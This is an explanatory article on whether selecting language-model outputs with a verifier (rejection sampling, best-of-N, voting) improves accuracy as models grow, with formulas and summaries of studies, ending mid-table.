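# Whether selecting model outputs with a verifier improves correctness as models become more capable

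## What verifier-based selection is and how its benefit is measured

Verifier-based selection is a way of getting more reliable output from a language model. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers on different runs. Instead of taking the first answer, a user can generate several, check each one, and keep one that passes. The model that produces the candidate answers is called the generator, and whatever checks them, without access to the correct answer, is called the verifier.

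Verifier-based selection relies on answers being easier to check than to find, which they often are. For example, finding the prime factors of a large number is hard, but checking them only requires multiplying them. It is less clear whether selection stays as useful as models improve. A better generator leaves fewer errors to remove, and the remaining ones may be harder to detect, though a better verifier may detect more of them.

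### One problem, eight answers

Suppose a user asks how many whole numbers divide 360 exactly. The right answer is 24. The generator writes eight solutions. The verifier scores each one between 0 and 1 and accepts any that score above 0.5.

| Solution | Answer | Correct | Score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | no | 0.30 | reject |
| 2 | 24 | yes | 0.45 | reject |
| 3 | 18 | no | 0.40 | reject |
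| 4 | 24 | yes | 0.70 | accept |
| 5 | 12 | no | 0.10 | reject |
| 6 | 18 | no | 0.85 | accept |
| 7 | 24 | yes | 0.80 | accept |
| 8 | 18 | no | 0.35 | reject |

The answer 18 comes from incorrectly factoring 360 as 2² × 3² × 5, which equals 180. The verifier accepts three solutions, including one with this error, and rejects one correct solution.

Rejection sampling draws solutions one at a time and returns the first that the verifier accepts. With these eight solutions, it discards the first three and returns the fourth, which is correct. A variant draws the whole batch and returns one of the accepted solutions at random, which gives the right answer two times in three. Best-of-N draws a fixed number of solutions, N, and returns the one with the highest score, which here is the sixth and is wrong. The accuracy of rejection sampling therefore depends on how often accepted solutions are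 correct on average, and that of best-of-N on how often the top-scoring ones are. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, analyzes both procedures mathematically and concludes that which one does better has to be measured for each verifier.

Studies also differ in what they do when the verifier accepts nothing. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) allowed ten attempts and then kept the last one. Iyengar counted the task as failed. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used the generator's accuracy without a verifier. This choice can change the results on hard tasks, where verifiers reject many answers.

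Working systems often apply several checks in sequence. A program-repair system from Stanford generates ten candidate edits for each bug, along with tests written by the model. It keeps the three edits that pass the most tests, and a separate model-driven step then chooses among them.

### Kinds of verifier, and voting without one

Verifiers in the literature include software tests, proof checkers and language-model judges. Software tests run a candidate program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. Proof checkers check that every step follows in a proof written in a formal language, such as Lean. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) call a proof checker an oracle because any proof it accepts is certain to be valid. They class tests and language-model judges as imperfect.

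Developers train reward models to give outputs a numerical score. *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (Venktesh, Rathee and Anand, 2025) divides them into outcome reward models, which score only the final answer, and process reward models, which score each step of the reasoning. A generative verifier is a language model that writes out its reasoning about a candidate and then gives a verdict.

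Coarse scores can leave attempts tied, which makes it harder for a verifier to pick the best one. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) studied a model that scored attempts at Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks for agents. When the model had to give a single score, 27% of comparisons ended in a tie. Averaging over the model's probabilities for each possible score broke many of the ties, and the share of pairs in which the successful attempt scored higher rose from 73.1% to 77.5%.

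Majority voting uses no verifier and returns the generator's most common answer. Among the eight solutions above, that is 18, with four votes against three for 24. The method fails when the most common answer is wrong, and it is hard to apply when no two outputs are alike, as with programs or essays. Some researchers count it as a form of verification, but *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (Fadeeva, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists it as a baseline without a verifier and distinguishes it from weighted voting, which adds up the verifier's scores for each answer. In the example, weighted voting returns 24, by 1.95 to 1.90.

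### Coverage, acceptance rates and the two classes

The solve rate, p, is the probability that one sampled output is correct on a given task. Coverage is the probability that at least one of N outputs is correct. For independent samples on one task it equals 1 − (1 − p)^N, so a generator with a solve rate of 3/8 has a coverage of about 98% at eight samples. Across a set of tasks, coverage grows more slowly than the average solve rate suggests, because failures are concentrated on the same tasks. In Iyengar's example, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from 2024, solved 27% of attempts at a set of competition maths problems. Ten attempts would give 96% coverage if all the problems were equally hard, but the measured coverage was 61%.

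Coverage limits what selection can achieve, since no verifier can pick a correct answer from a batch that has none. But high coverage doesn't guarantee that the selection method will pick a correct answer. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) increased the number of samples from the same model from 100 to 10,000. Coverage rose from 82.9% to 98.44%, while the best result from majority voting or reward models rose only from 40.50% to 41.41%.

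Newer systems have narrowed the gap, though unevenly. On the second version of Terminal-Bench, Kwok and colleagues reached 86.5% with selection, while the runs pooled from the whole public leaderboard contained a success for 98.9% of tasks. In *TCS-BENCH* (2026), a benchmark of research-level proofs in theoretical computer science, an automated choice between two models' proofs scored 71.0%, and at least one of the two proofs was correct on 72.3% of problems. Choosing between two candidates is easier than finding one good answer among thousands. The review *When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?* (2026) distinguishes coverage, the accuracy of selection when a correct candidate exists, and the accuracy of the returned answer.

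Two rates describe a verifier's errors. The true acceptance rate, t, is the share of correct outputs that it accepts (two of three in the example). The false acceptance rate, f, is the share of wrong outputs that it accepts (one of five). Most papers call these the true and false positive rates. The share of accepted outputs that are wrong, one in three here, is different from both.

The terms are easy to confuse because Stroebl and colleagues use "false positive rate" for the error share among accepted outputs, while Iyengar uses it for f. Stroebl and colleagues report a higher error share for weaker generators, and Iyengar reports a higher f for stronger ones. These findings can both hold, because a larger fraction of a strong generator's wrong programs may pass the tests, yet it may write so few wrong programs that they make up a smaller share of everything that passes.

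The rates depend on two sets of outputs. The intended class contains everything the user would count as correct, and the accepted class contains everything the verifier accepts. Stroebl and colleagues describe a programming task that asked for a function returning only the positive numbers in a list. One candidate also turned decimals into integers. The original tests contained only integers, so the program passed, but it failed a fuller set of tests. It was therefore in the accepted class but not the intended class, and further sampling against the same tests would only turn up more programs like it.

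### Three measures of benefit

Accuracy after selection is the probability that the returned output is correct, which depends on the solve rate and both acceptance rates. The gain is accuracy after selection minus the solve rate. The relative gain is the gain divided by the room left for improvement, which is 1 minus the solve rate. If the user picks at random among the three accepted solutions to the problem about 360, accuracy after selection is 0.67, the gain is 0.29 and the relative gain is 0.47.

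*Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced the relative measure because a generator that is already right 99% of the time can gain at most one percentage point, however good the verifier, and its few remaining errors are likely to be subtle. The choice of measure can reverse a conclusion about scale, so a claim that selection helps more or less as models scale means little unless the reader knows which measure was used. If selection lifts a weak model from 50% to 70% and a strong one from 90% to 95%, the strong model's gain is smaller (5 points versus 20), but its relative gain is larger (5/10, or 0.5, versus 20/50, or 0.4).

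Hou (2026), in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, drew 32 answers to each of 512 school maths questions from a model with one billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, and a common measure of its size). That is tiny by current standards, but the experiment held the answers fixed and varied only the verifier, by randomly reversing a set share of a perfect grader's verdicts. The accuracies below are Hou's, and the other two columns are calculated from them.

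| Method of selection | Accuracy | Gain | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single sample | 0.209 | – | – |
| Majority vote | 0.455 | 0.246 | 0.31 |
| Perfect verifier | 0.772 | 0.563 | 0.71 |
| 10% of verdicts reversed | 0.531 | 0.322 | 0.41 |
| 30% of verdicts reversed | 0.287 | 0.078 | 0.10 |
| 50% of verdicts reversed | 0.211 | 0.002 | 0.00 |

Even the perfect verifier can reach only 0.772, the coverage of the batch. Hou also tried a verifier that checked only whether an answer had the required format. It reached 0.213, hardly better than no selection, because the set of well-formatted answers differed so much from the set of correct ones.

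A verifier's measured benefit depends as much on the baseline as on the measure. The verifier with 30% of its verdicts reversed still improves on a single sample, but majority voting on the same answers does far better without one. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026), a study of questions about videos, found that when voting had already reached the best result the candidates allowed, adding a verifier did not help and sometimes did significant harm.

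Studies also divide the gain by different denominators. Hou uses the largest gain the batch allows, which is coverage minus the solve rate, and reports that the verifier with 10% of its verdicts reversed keeps 57% of the attainable gain. The relative gain in the table is 0.41. Song and colleagues calculate the relative gain for each question and then average, which gives a different figure again when questions differ in difficulty.

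### What "more capable" means

Studies measure model capability in different ways. Song and colleagues rank models by training compute, the amount of calculation used in initial training. Lu and colleagues use parameter count and the model's own accuracy as a solver. Zhou and colleagues use the solve rate, estimated from 64 samples per problem. These measures usually rise together, but additional training in reasoning can raise a model's solve rate without changing its size. The models in these controlled studies date mostly from 2023 to 2025, and the open ones have at most 72 billion parameters. Today's leading systems are much stronger, so extending the trends to them is only a reasonable guess.

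The benefit also depends on whether the generator or the verifier improves. The same model may fill both roles (self-verification), in which case any improvement to it changes both. If the verifier is a separate model, from the generator's family or another, researchers can vary one while holding the other fixed. Song and colleagues did this and found that the gain grew with a more capable verifier and shrank with a more capable generator, so the effect of improving both at once depends on which change is larger.

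Researchers began varying the two separately soon after the first verifiers were trained. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI (2021) had a model generate 100 solutions to each of several thousand school maths problems, marked each solution right or wrong by its final answer alone, and trained a verifier to predict the mark. For each new problem, the generator wrote 100 solutions and the system returned the one the verifier scored highest. With this selection, a model of 6 billion parameters slightly outperformed one of 175 billion that answered once.

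When Cobbe and colleagues varied the sizes of the generator and verifier independently, a large generator with a small verifier did significantly better than a small generator with a large verifier. They suspected that the verifier was often relying on rather coarse cues instead of checking the reasoning thoroughly. Accuracy rose up to about 400 solutions per problem and then fell, which they attributed to the growing risk of including a wrong solution that the verifier rates highly.

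Researchers have since taken three positions. The first is that selection helps more as models grow. Song and colleagues found that with some methods of self-verification, the relative gain rose steadily with training compute. The second is that selection helps less as the generator improves, because verifiers are more likely to miss the errors strong generators make, as Zhou and colleagues found. The third is that false acceptances limit accuracy after selection, no matter how many outputs are sampled. Stroebl and colleagues argue that this is true of any verifier that sometimes accepts a wrong answer.

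## How accuracy after selection depends on the solve rate and the verifier's errors

The three positions differ on how a verifier's errors change as models improve, but not on how to calculate accuracy from those errors. This calculation explains why studies of similar systems can report opposite trends.

### The odds that an accepted output is correct

If a generator solves a task 30% of the time, about 30 of 100 samples will be correct and 70 will be wrong. A verifier that accepts 90% of correct outputs and 20% of wrong ones will then accept 27 correct samples and 14 wrong ones. The chance that an accepted output is correct is therefore 27/(27 + 14), or about 0.66.

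In symbols, a sample is both correct and accepted with probability tp, and both wrong and accepted with probability f(1 − p). If the system keeps sampling until something passes, then

accuracy after selection = tp / (tp + f(1 − p))

This is Bayes' rule, and it is easier to read as odds, meaning the probability that an output is correct divided by the probability that it is wrong:

odds after selection = p/(1 − p) × t/f

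In the example, the odds that an output is correct start at 3 to 7, and selection multiplies them by 0.9/0.2, or 4.5. If t equals f, selection doesn't change the odds. If f is zero, every accepted output is correct, even if the generator rarely succeeds.

Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, derived the same expression for rejection sampling on a single question. To check it, they drew 1,000 answers to each of a few school maths questions from small Qwen and Llama models, estimated the acceptance rates, and predicted the accuracy of selection. They used the same answers to estimate the rates and to simulate selection, so the close fit confirms the arithmetic but doesn't show that the expression can predict fresh results. They also give the average number of samples needed to get one that passes, 1/(tp + f(1 − p)), which is 2.4 in the example and 3.7 if the solve rate drops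 to 0.1.

False rejections do less damage than false acceptances. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) describes rejecting a correct answer as reducing throughput, not precision, because the system tries again. This holds for any single rejection, but the odds that an accepted output is correct depend on the ratio of t to f, so rejecting more correct outputs lowers accuracy if the verifier doesn't also reject more wrong ones. Halving t in the example cuts accuracy from 0.66 to 0.49.

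The two kinds of verifier error differ most in their effect on accuracy when tasks are hard. If the solve rate is 0.02, a verifier that rejects a fifth of correct outputs but never accepts a wrong one will still eventually return a correct answer. One that accepts every correct output and 5% of wrong ones reaches an accuracy of only 0.29, because 98% of the outputs it checks are wrong.

*Give Up to Get More* (Bae, 2026) examined how to divide a fixed number of attempts among many maths, coding and proof problems. Directing attempts towards problems that a related model had solved before raised the share solved in the hardest set from 14% to 27%. The benefit remained when the verifier rejected 20% of correct answers, but almost disappeared when it accepted 5% of wrong ones.

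The formula also shows that precision, the share of accepted outputs that are correct, is a poor way to compare verifiers across generators, because the same verifier has higher precision when it judges a better generator. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) trained copies of one model with rewards from two different verifiers. The smaller verifier had lower precision, but each verifier was judging a differently trained copy, and the paper warns that the difference could come from the verifiers or from the models they judged.

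### What a limited number of samples returns

Real systems stop after some number of samples, N. Iyengar gives the probability that a system returns a correct output in that case:

S = (a/s)(1 − (1 − s)^N), where a = tp and s = tp + f(1 − p)

Here s is the probability that the verifier accepts a sample, and a is the probability that a sample is both accepted and correct. The first factor, a/s, is the accuracy of an accepted output from the previous formula. The second factor is the probability that the verifier accepts at least one of the N samples, since it rejects all of them with probability (1 − s)^N. As N grows, the second factor approaches 1 and S approaches a/s.

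The formula assumes that the system picks at random among the accepted outputs and that returning nothing counts as failure. It also assumes that samples for the same task are independent. An agent that revises its work after seeing why an attempt failed breaks that assumption. Iyengar also warns that near-duplicate answers could bias the results, especially when N is large.

The table applies the formula to a hard task, with p = 0.1, t = 0.9 and f = 0.2.

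| Samples | Coverage | Accuracy after selection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 4 | 0.34 | 0.24 |
| 16 | 0.81 | 0.33 |
| 64 | 1.00 | 0.33 |

With 16 samples, the batch contains a correct output 81% of the time, but the system returns one only 33% of the time. Increasing the batch to 64 samples makes it almost certain to contain a correct output, but raises accuracy by less than one percentage point. At that size, the verifier accepts at least one output in nearly every batch, and two thirds of the outputs it accepts are wrong.

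With one sample, selection does slightly worse than no selection, because the verifier sometimes rejects a correct output and the system has no other to return. Iyengar found a larger loss for a software agent on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real programming issues. Filtering the agent's single attempt through a language-model verifier lowered the share of issues resolved from 32.5% to 25.1%. A system that returns its last attempt when nothing passes avoids this loss, because it returns its only sample even if the verifier rejects it.

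The gap between coverage and accuracy can be just as wide in real data. In the maths samples of Brown and colleagues, coverage reached 98% while the accuracy of majority voting, by Iyengar's calculation, stayed near 43%. Voting levels off for a related reason. With enough samples, the vote settles on the generator's most common answer to each problem, so accuracy approaches the share of problems on which that answer is correct. The limit a/s doesn't apply here because voting has no acceptance rates.

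Brown and colleagues found that on some problems no more than 1% of the samples were correct. A vote will almost never select the correct answers to these problems. A verifier could, but at a solve rate of 1%, an accepted output is more likely to be right than wrong only if the verifier accepts correct outputs at more than 99 times the rate it accepts wrong ones.

Best-of-N picks the highest-scoring output in a batch of N rather than applying a fixed pass mark. Increasing N has much the same effect as raising a pass mark, which lowers both t and f, so accuracy depends on the ratio of t to f among the highest scores. Dorner and colleagues proved that best-of-N and rejection sampling approach the same accuracy as N grows and the pass mark rises.

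Choosing the answer with the highest verifier score is not always the most accurate method. In Iyengar's data, choosing the answer with the highest combined score from a group of verifiers gave 86% to 93% accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition maths problems, while choosing among answers that language-model judges had accepted gave about 81%. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the same combined score gave about 43%, less than the 46% to 49% from a single judge.

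### A better generator with an unchanged verifier

Suppose the generator improves while t stays at 0.9 and f at 0.2. The figures below come from the formula for a single task with unlimited samples, not from measurements.

| Solve rate | Accuracy after selection | Gain | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.26 |
| 0.3 | 0.66 | 0.36 | 0.51 |
| 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| 0.7 | 0.91 | 0.21 | 0.71 |
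| 0.9 | 0.98 | 0.08 | 0.76 |

Accuracy and relative gain rise all the way down the table. The gain rises until the solve rate reaches about 0.32, then falls. A study of weak models, with solve rates between 0.1 and 0.3, would therefore find that selection adds more as models improve, while a study of stronger models, with solve rates between 0.5 and 0.9, would find that it adds less. Both findings would be correct, but neither would show whether the verifier was getting better or worse.

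The gain from selection peaks at an intermediate solve rate because a weak generator produces few correct outputs to find and a strong one produces few errors to remove. The peak is at p = 1/(1 + √(t/f)), where p is the solve rate and t and f are the rates at which the verifier accepts correct and wrong outputs. It therefore moves lower as the verifier becomes more accurate. If the verifier accepts correct outputs 9 times as often as wrong ones, the peak is at 0.25. If it accepts them 100 times as often, the peak is at 0.09, and most useful generators already have higher solve rates than that.

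When the number of samples is limited, the gain from a perfect verifier also peaks, at a solve rate of about 0.17 with 16 samples. Bae shows a similar peak for each additional attempt. After k attempts, one more adds p(1 − p)^k to coverage, where p is the solve rate, and this is largest when p = 1/(k + 1). For example, the tenth attempt adds most on tasks that the generator solves one time in ten.

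As the solve rate rises, selection removes a larger share of the original errors, even if the verifier does not improve and still accepts a fifth of wrong outputs. Each rejection leads to a new sample, which a better generator is more likely to get right. The share removed is 1 − f/s, where f is the fraction of wrong outputs the verifier accepts and s is the fraction of all outputs it accepts. As the solve rate approaches 1, s approaches t, the fraction of correct outputs the verifier accepts, so the share removed approaches 1 − f/t, or 0.78 here.

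### When the verifier's errors change too

Because f measures how often the verifier accepts a particular generator's mistakes, changing the generator can change f even if the verifier stays the same. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* points out that a verifier may be excellent at catching random errors and still miss the ones its generator tends to make. Unit tests, for example, accept a larger share of wrong programs when stronger models write them.

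The odds formula leads to a simple condition for whether accuracy still improves. This condition is a derivation, not an experimental result:

Accuracy after selection rises only if the odds of a correct output, p/(1 − p), grow by a larger factor than f/t.

Suppose a better generator raises the solve rate from 0.5 to 0.7, so the odds of a correct output rise from 1 to 2.33. If t stays at 0.9 while f rises from 0.2 to 0.6, f/t triples, which outweighs the improvement in the odds. Accuracy after selection therefore falls from 0.82 to 0.78, though it is still higher than the 0.7 accuracy of a single sample.

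Smaller increases in f have different effects on the three measures of benefit:

| Solve rate | False acceptance rate | Accuracy after selection | Gain | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.82 | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.91 | 0.21 | 0.71 |
| 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.84 | 0.14 | 0.47 |
| 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.78 | 0.08 | 0.26 |

The gain is lower in every case than in the first row. The relative gain falls once f passes about 0.26, but accuracy falls only once f passes about 0.47. Between those two values, the verifier removes a smaller share of the errors, but the user still gets more correct answers. Whether accuracy after selection falls depends on both how much harder a stronger generator's mistakes are to detect and how much rarer they are, so evidence that they are harder to detect is not enough to show that it will fall.

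When a generator is already strong, a small rise in its solve rate can offset a large rise in the verifier's false positive rate, f. Raising the solve rate from 90% to 95% halves the number of errors and raises the odds of a correct output from 9 to 19. With t at 0.9, f could then double from 0.2 to 0.4 and accuracy after selection would stay at about 0.98. But selection would add only 0.03 to accuracy instead of 0.08, so the extra samples would help much less.

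The condition also implies that accuracy rises if t/f rises while the generator stays the same. In self-verification, p and t/f can change at once, so a study needs to measure p, t and f separately for each model. A single error rate, such as verifier disagreement, is not enough because it combines false acceptances with false rejections.

### Why averages over tasks mislead

All of these formulas describe one task. Benchmarks contain many, and putting average rates into the formulas can give badly wrong answers.

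Coverage is the simplest case. In the earlier example, Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached 61% coverage with ten attempts, below the 96% predicted if all problems were equally hard. Iyengar traces the difference to 44 of the 128 problems, which the model almost never solved. Treating those 44 as unsolvable and the rest as equally hard lowers the prediction to 65%.

The same thing happens with accuracy after selection. Suppose the generator solves half the tasks 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, and the verifier has t = 0.9 and f = 0.2 on all of them. The system reaches an accuracy of 0.98 on the easy tasks and 0.33 on the hard ones, for an average of 0.65. Applying the formula to the average solve rate of 0.5 gives 0.82 instead.

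Pooling the accepted outputs from all the tasks doesn't solve the problem. In this example, 82% of the pooled outputs are correct, but about three quarters of the pool comes from the easy tasks, because the verifier accepts 83% of outputs on those and only 27% on the hard ones. A system that returns one answer per task gives the two groups equal weight.

This affects verifier gain, which Lu and colleagues define as the verifier's precision over a whole dataset minus the generator's accuracy. They tested it on 144 pairs of generators and verifiers, and it predicted the improvement from rejection sampling better with ten attempts than with three. Comparing pairs this way takes little compute, but verifier gain can overstate how much selection will help when tasks vary widely in difficulty.

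Iyengar's figures for MATH-500 allow a check of the formula on real data. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct wrote 100 answers to each problem, of which about 78% were correct. Eight language-model judges accepted, on average, 93.1% of the correct answers and 50.7% of the wrong ones. With those averages, the formula gives an accuracy of 87%. Selection with the judges reached about 81%, a gain of about 3 percentage points instead of the predicted 9.

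Verifiers can also be more accurate on some tasks than on others. The table shows four calculated cases with the same averages over tasks: a solve rate of 0.5, a true acceptance rate of 0.9 and a false acceptance rate of 0.2.

| Tasks | Accuracy after selection |
|---|---|
| All alike | 0.82 |
| Half easy (p = 0.9), half hard (p = 0.1), with f = 0.2 on both | 0.65 |
| Half easy with f = 0, half hard with f = 0.4 | 0.60 |
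| Half easy with f = 0.4, half hard with f = 0 | 0.98 |

False acceptances do the most harm on hard tasks, where there are many wrong outputs to accept. The average f doesn't show whether they occur on those tasks.

In practice, acceptance rates vary with difficulty. On GPQA, Iyengar found that both t and f were correlated with how hard a question was. Each call went to a judge picked at random from a pool of eight. With 16 samples, taking the majority verdict of nine calls instead of one raised accuracy by 3.3 percentage points. Iyengar predicted this correctly by using separate rates for each question, whereas average rates gave a prediction of 7.3 points. On SWE-bench Verified, the verifier was more lenient on easy issues, and allowing for this halved the forecasting error.

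Mixed difficulty also explains a result that surprised Stroebl and colleagues. As they allowed more attempts, a larger share of the programs that passed the tests were wrong. The attempts were independent, so later attempts at a given task were no worse than earlier ones. But the tasks were mostly either very easy or very hard. Programs for the easy tasks passed within a few attempts, so the later attempts were at the hard tasks, where a program that passes is more likely to be wrong.

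*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) describes the same effect in selecting maths solutions for training. Suppose a verifier accepts every correct solution and 1% of wrong ones. If one in ten solutions passes on a problem, about 9% of the passing solutions are wrong. If one in fifty passes, about half are wrong. If one in a hundred passes, they could all be wrong. When human experts rechecked accepted solutions, they found a higher share of wrong ones on problems that had needed more samples.

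Average accuracy can hide large differences between questions. Sarkar and Baichoo (2026), in *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust*, studied best-of-N on 185 sets of scored answers. With 64 samples, about three quarters of the variance in whether the selected answer was correct came from differences between questions. On one set of maths problems, average accuracy rose smoothly with more samples, while the curves for single questions ranged from 0 to 1. Two generators with the same average solve rate can therefore benefit by very different amounts from the same verifier, depending on which questions each tends to get wrong.

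## The case that selection helps more as models grow

The optimistic view is that the solve rate and t/f, the ratio of the verifier's true acceptance rate to its false acceptance rate, both improve as models grow. A larger model solves more tasks and should be better at telling correct answers from wrong ones. It may even recognize a correct solution that it can rarely produce.

*Sample, Scrutinize and Scale* (Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi, 2025) gives an example from the AIME, an American maths competition for school students. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024, wrote 200 solutions to one problem. Of these, 124 gave the answer 1, and only one gave the correct answer, 601. Majority voting fails on this problem, and more samples would not fix that. But when the same model checked the solutions, it gave the correct one a score of 98% and the best-scoring wrong one 76%.

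For the optimistic view to hold, verifiers must also improve fast enough to keep up with the subtler errors of stronger generators.

### Self-verification across model sizes

The main evidence for this view is a study that Song and colleagues published in December 2024. They tested 21 models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems. They also ran experiments on MATH, a harder set of competition problems. They used base models, which have learned to predict text but haven't been trained further to act as assistants. That further training can include practice at self-checking, which would have made the models harder to compare.

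Each model wrote 128 solutions to every problem and then judged its own work in three ways:

- **Multiple choice:** the score is the probability that the model assigns to the word "Correct" rather than "Incorrect".
- **Written check:** the model justifies its judgement in up to 50 words, then gives a mark from 1 to 10 or a simple verdict.
- **Tournament:** the model compares solutions in pairs, and the winners go on to the next round.

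For the first two, the system kept the solutions that scored above a threshold.

With the written mark, relative gain rose with training compute. Song and colleagues conjecture that each tenfold increase in compute adds about the same amount to the relative gain, though that amount differs between model families. On GSM8K, the relative gain of the Qwen-1.5 models rose from about zero at 0.5 billion parameters to 15.0% at 72 billion, with a small dip at 7 billion.

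Absolute gain showed no such trend. It was 2.1 percentage points for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen-1.5 model, 2.5 points for the 72-billion-parameter model, and slightly lower for the sizes in between.

Song and colleagues conclude that the smallest models cannot improve by checking themselves, but their results include exceptions. The written check added less than one point each for Qwen-2 0.5B and Llama-2 7B, but one version of the multiple-choice check added 4.6 points for Qwen-2 0.5B and 2.3 for Llama-2 7B.

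The trend also depends on how the model checks its work. With one multiple-choice threshold, Qwen-1.5 7B gained 7.4 points while the 14B model lost 5.6. The trend did not hold reliably for models trained as assistants, the kind most people use. It appeared in Llama-2-Chat, which has only three sizes, but not in Qwen-1.5-Chat or Qwen-2.5-Instruct. Even among base models, the trend may be specific to maths. Song and colleagues found almost no gain on trivia questions, and on Sudoku only the largest models gained much.

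### How much of the trend comes from better verification

Relative gain rises with the solve rate even when the verifier's error rates stay the same, so the trend doesn't by itself show that larger models verify better. If r stands for t/f, the relative gain on a single task is

relative gain = p(r − 1) / (1 + p(r − 1))

When r is close to 1, the relative gain is almost proportional to the solve rate p, so doubling p nearly doubles the gain even if verification does not improve.

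Rearranging the formula also gives an estimate of r from a model's solve rate and relative gain. The table lists these estimates for two model families, using the results for the written mark on GSM8K. The last column is a rough calculation that assumes the same r for every problem.

| Model | Solve rate | Gain (points) | Relative gain | Estimated t/f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 11.6% | 0.25 | 0.4% | 1.03 |
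| Llama-2 13B | 21.6% | 0.97 | 1.8% | 1.08 |
| Llama-2 70B | 48.4% | 3.44 | 12.2% | 1.29 |
| Qwen-2 0.5B | 26.2% | 0.64 | 1.6% | 1.06 |
| Qwen-2 1.5B | 48.8% | 2.78 | 10.0% | 1.23 |
| Qwen-2 7B | 76.4% | 1.97 | 13.7% | 1.21 |
| Qwen-2 72B | 81.7% | 2.08 | 14.3% | 1.20 |

In the Llama-2 family, most of the rise in relative gain comes from better verification. If t/f had stayed at 1.03, the 70B model's relative gain would have been under 2% instead of 12.2%. In the Qwen-2 family, t/f improves between 0.5B and 1.5B parameters and then levels off. The higher solve rate is enough to explain the rise in relative gain from 1.5B to 72B. In the Qwen-1.5 family, relative gain rose from 3.1% at 1.8B parameters to 15.0% at 72B, and roughly a third of that increase would have happened with an unchanged t/f.

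These estimates depend on averaging relative gain problem by problem, as Song and colleagues do, so that raising one problem from 90% to 92% counts as much as raising another from 10% to 28%. Dividing the average gain by the average room for improvement gives lower figures, which for Qwen-2 are 0.9%, 5.4%, 8.4% and 11.4%. These still rise with model size, but the estimated t/f now rises slightly too, from 1.12 at 1.5 billion parameters to 1.16 at 72 billion, instead of staying flat.

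Larger models can be better at checking even when t/f is flat. Each model judges its own solutions, so if errors become harder to detect as models grow, larger models must be better verifiers just to keep t/f steady.

All of these verifiers were weak. Even the best one in the table accepted correct solutions only about 1.3 times as often as wrong ones. Every model whose scores Song and colleagues plotted gave 10 out of 10 more often than any other score. The study therefore shows how selection improves as verifiers go from almost useless to slightly useful, which may not predict what happens with much better ones.

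Parameter count also seems to matter less than overall ability. Llama-2 70B has nearly 50 times as many parameters as Qwen-2 1.5B, but the two models solved almost the same share of problems and have similar estimated ratios (1.29 and 1.23).

### Holding the generator fixed

Song and colleagues also had models in the Llama-2 and Qwen-2 families check one another's solutions. For any given generator, the gain was larger when the verifier had been trained with more compute. This is stronger evidence that larger models verify better, because the verifiers were checking the same solutions.

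For any given verifier, the gain fell as the generator improved, which Song and colleagues attribute to errors that are harder to detect. The results for the Llama-2 models support this explanation. Those models solve 12% to 48% of GSM8K problems, and in that range the gain would have risen with the solve rate if t/f had stayed at about 1.2. Above a solve rate of about 48%, the gain would shrink even if errors were no harder to detect, so the higher solve rate alone could explain part of the fall for stronger generators.

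*Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) trained verifiers of three sizes to judge solutions from a fixed generator, Gemini 1.0 Pro. Each solution's score was the average result of 32 written checks. In one problem, two streaming services cost $10 each, with 20% off for buying both. The generator's solution included the cost of only one. A conventional reward model scored this incorrect solution 0.999, while the generative verifier scored it 0.0015.

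The largest verifier, with 9 billion parameters, raised accuracy on GSM8K from 73% to 93.4%. Zhang and colleagues also trained verifiers only on GSM8K and tested them on the harder MATH problems. Accuracy after selection rose as verifier size increased from 2 to 7 to 9 billion parameters. However, the largest verifier came from a newer generation of Google's Gemma models than the other two, so size wasn't the only difference.

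*AgentV-RL* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar comparison with a verifier that can run Python code. The verifier checks each solution forwards from the premises and backwards from the conclusion. Verifiers of every size chose from the same 128 solutions per problem, which a 7-billion-parameter model had written. When the verifier grew from 0.6 to 1.7 billion parameters, accuracy rose from 62.2% to 68.0% on MATH-500 and from 43.1% to 48.3% on questions from China's university entrance exam.

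A verifier with 4 billion parameters reached 79.0% and 57.4%. The paper describes all three verifiers as untrained, but its scores for the largest are identical to those it reports for a specially trained version. Therefore, only the comparison between the verifiers with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters isolates the effect of size.

Zhao and colleagues compared two commercial models, Gemini 1.5 Pro and the much cheaper Gemini 1.5 Flash. The generator wrote 200 solutions to each question. The verifier checked each promising solution 50 times, first rewriting it as a formal proof. When the leading solutions had close scores, the verifier compared them directly. The table shows the number of questions answered correctly.

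| Generator | Verifier | AIME (of 15) | MATH (of 500) | LiveBench Math (of 200) | LiveBench Reasoning (of 140) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pro | none | 1 | 426 | 104 | 63 |
| Pro | Flash | 7 | 456 | 119 | 84 |
| Pro | Pro | 8 | 467 | 135 | 97 |
| Flash | none | 2 | 407 | 96 | 65 |
| Flash | Flash | 5 | 445 | 104 | 84 |

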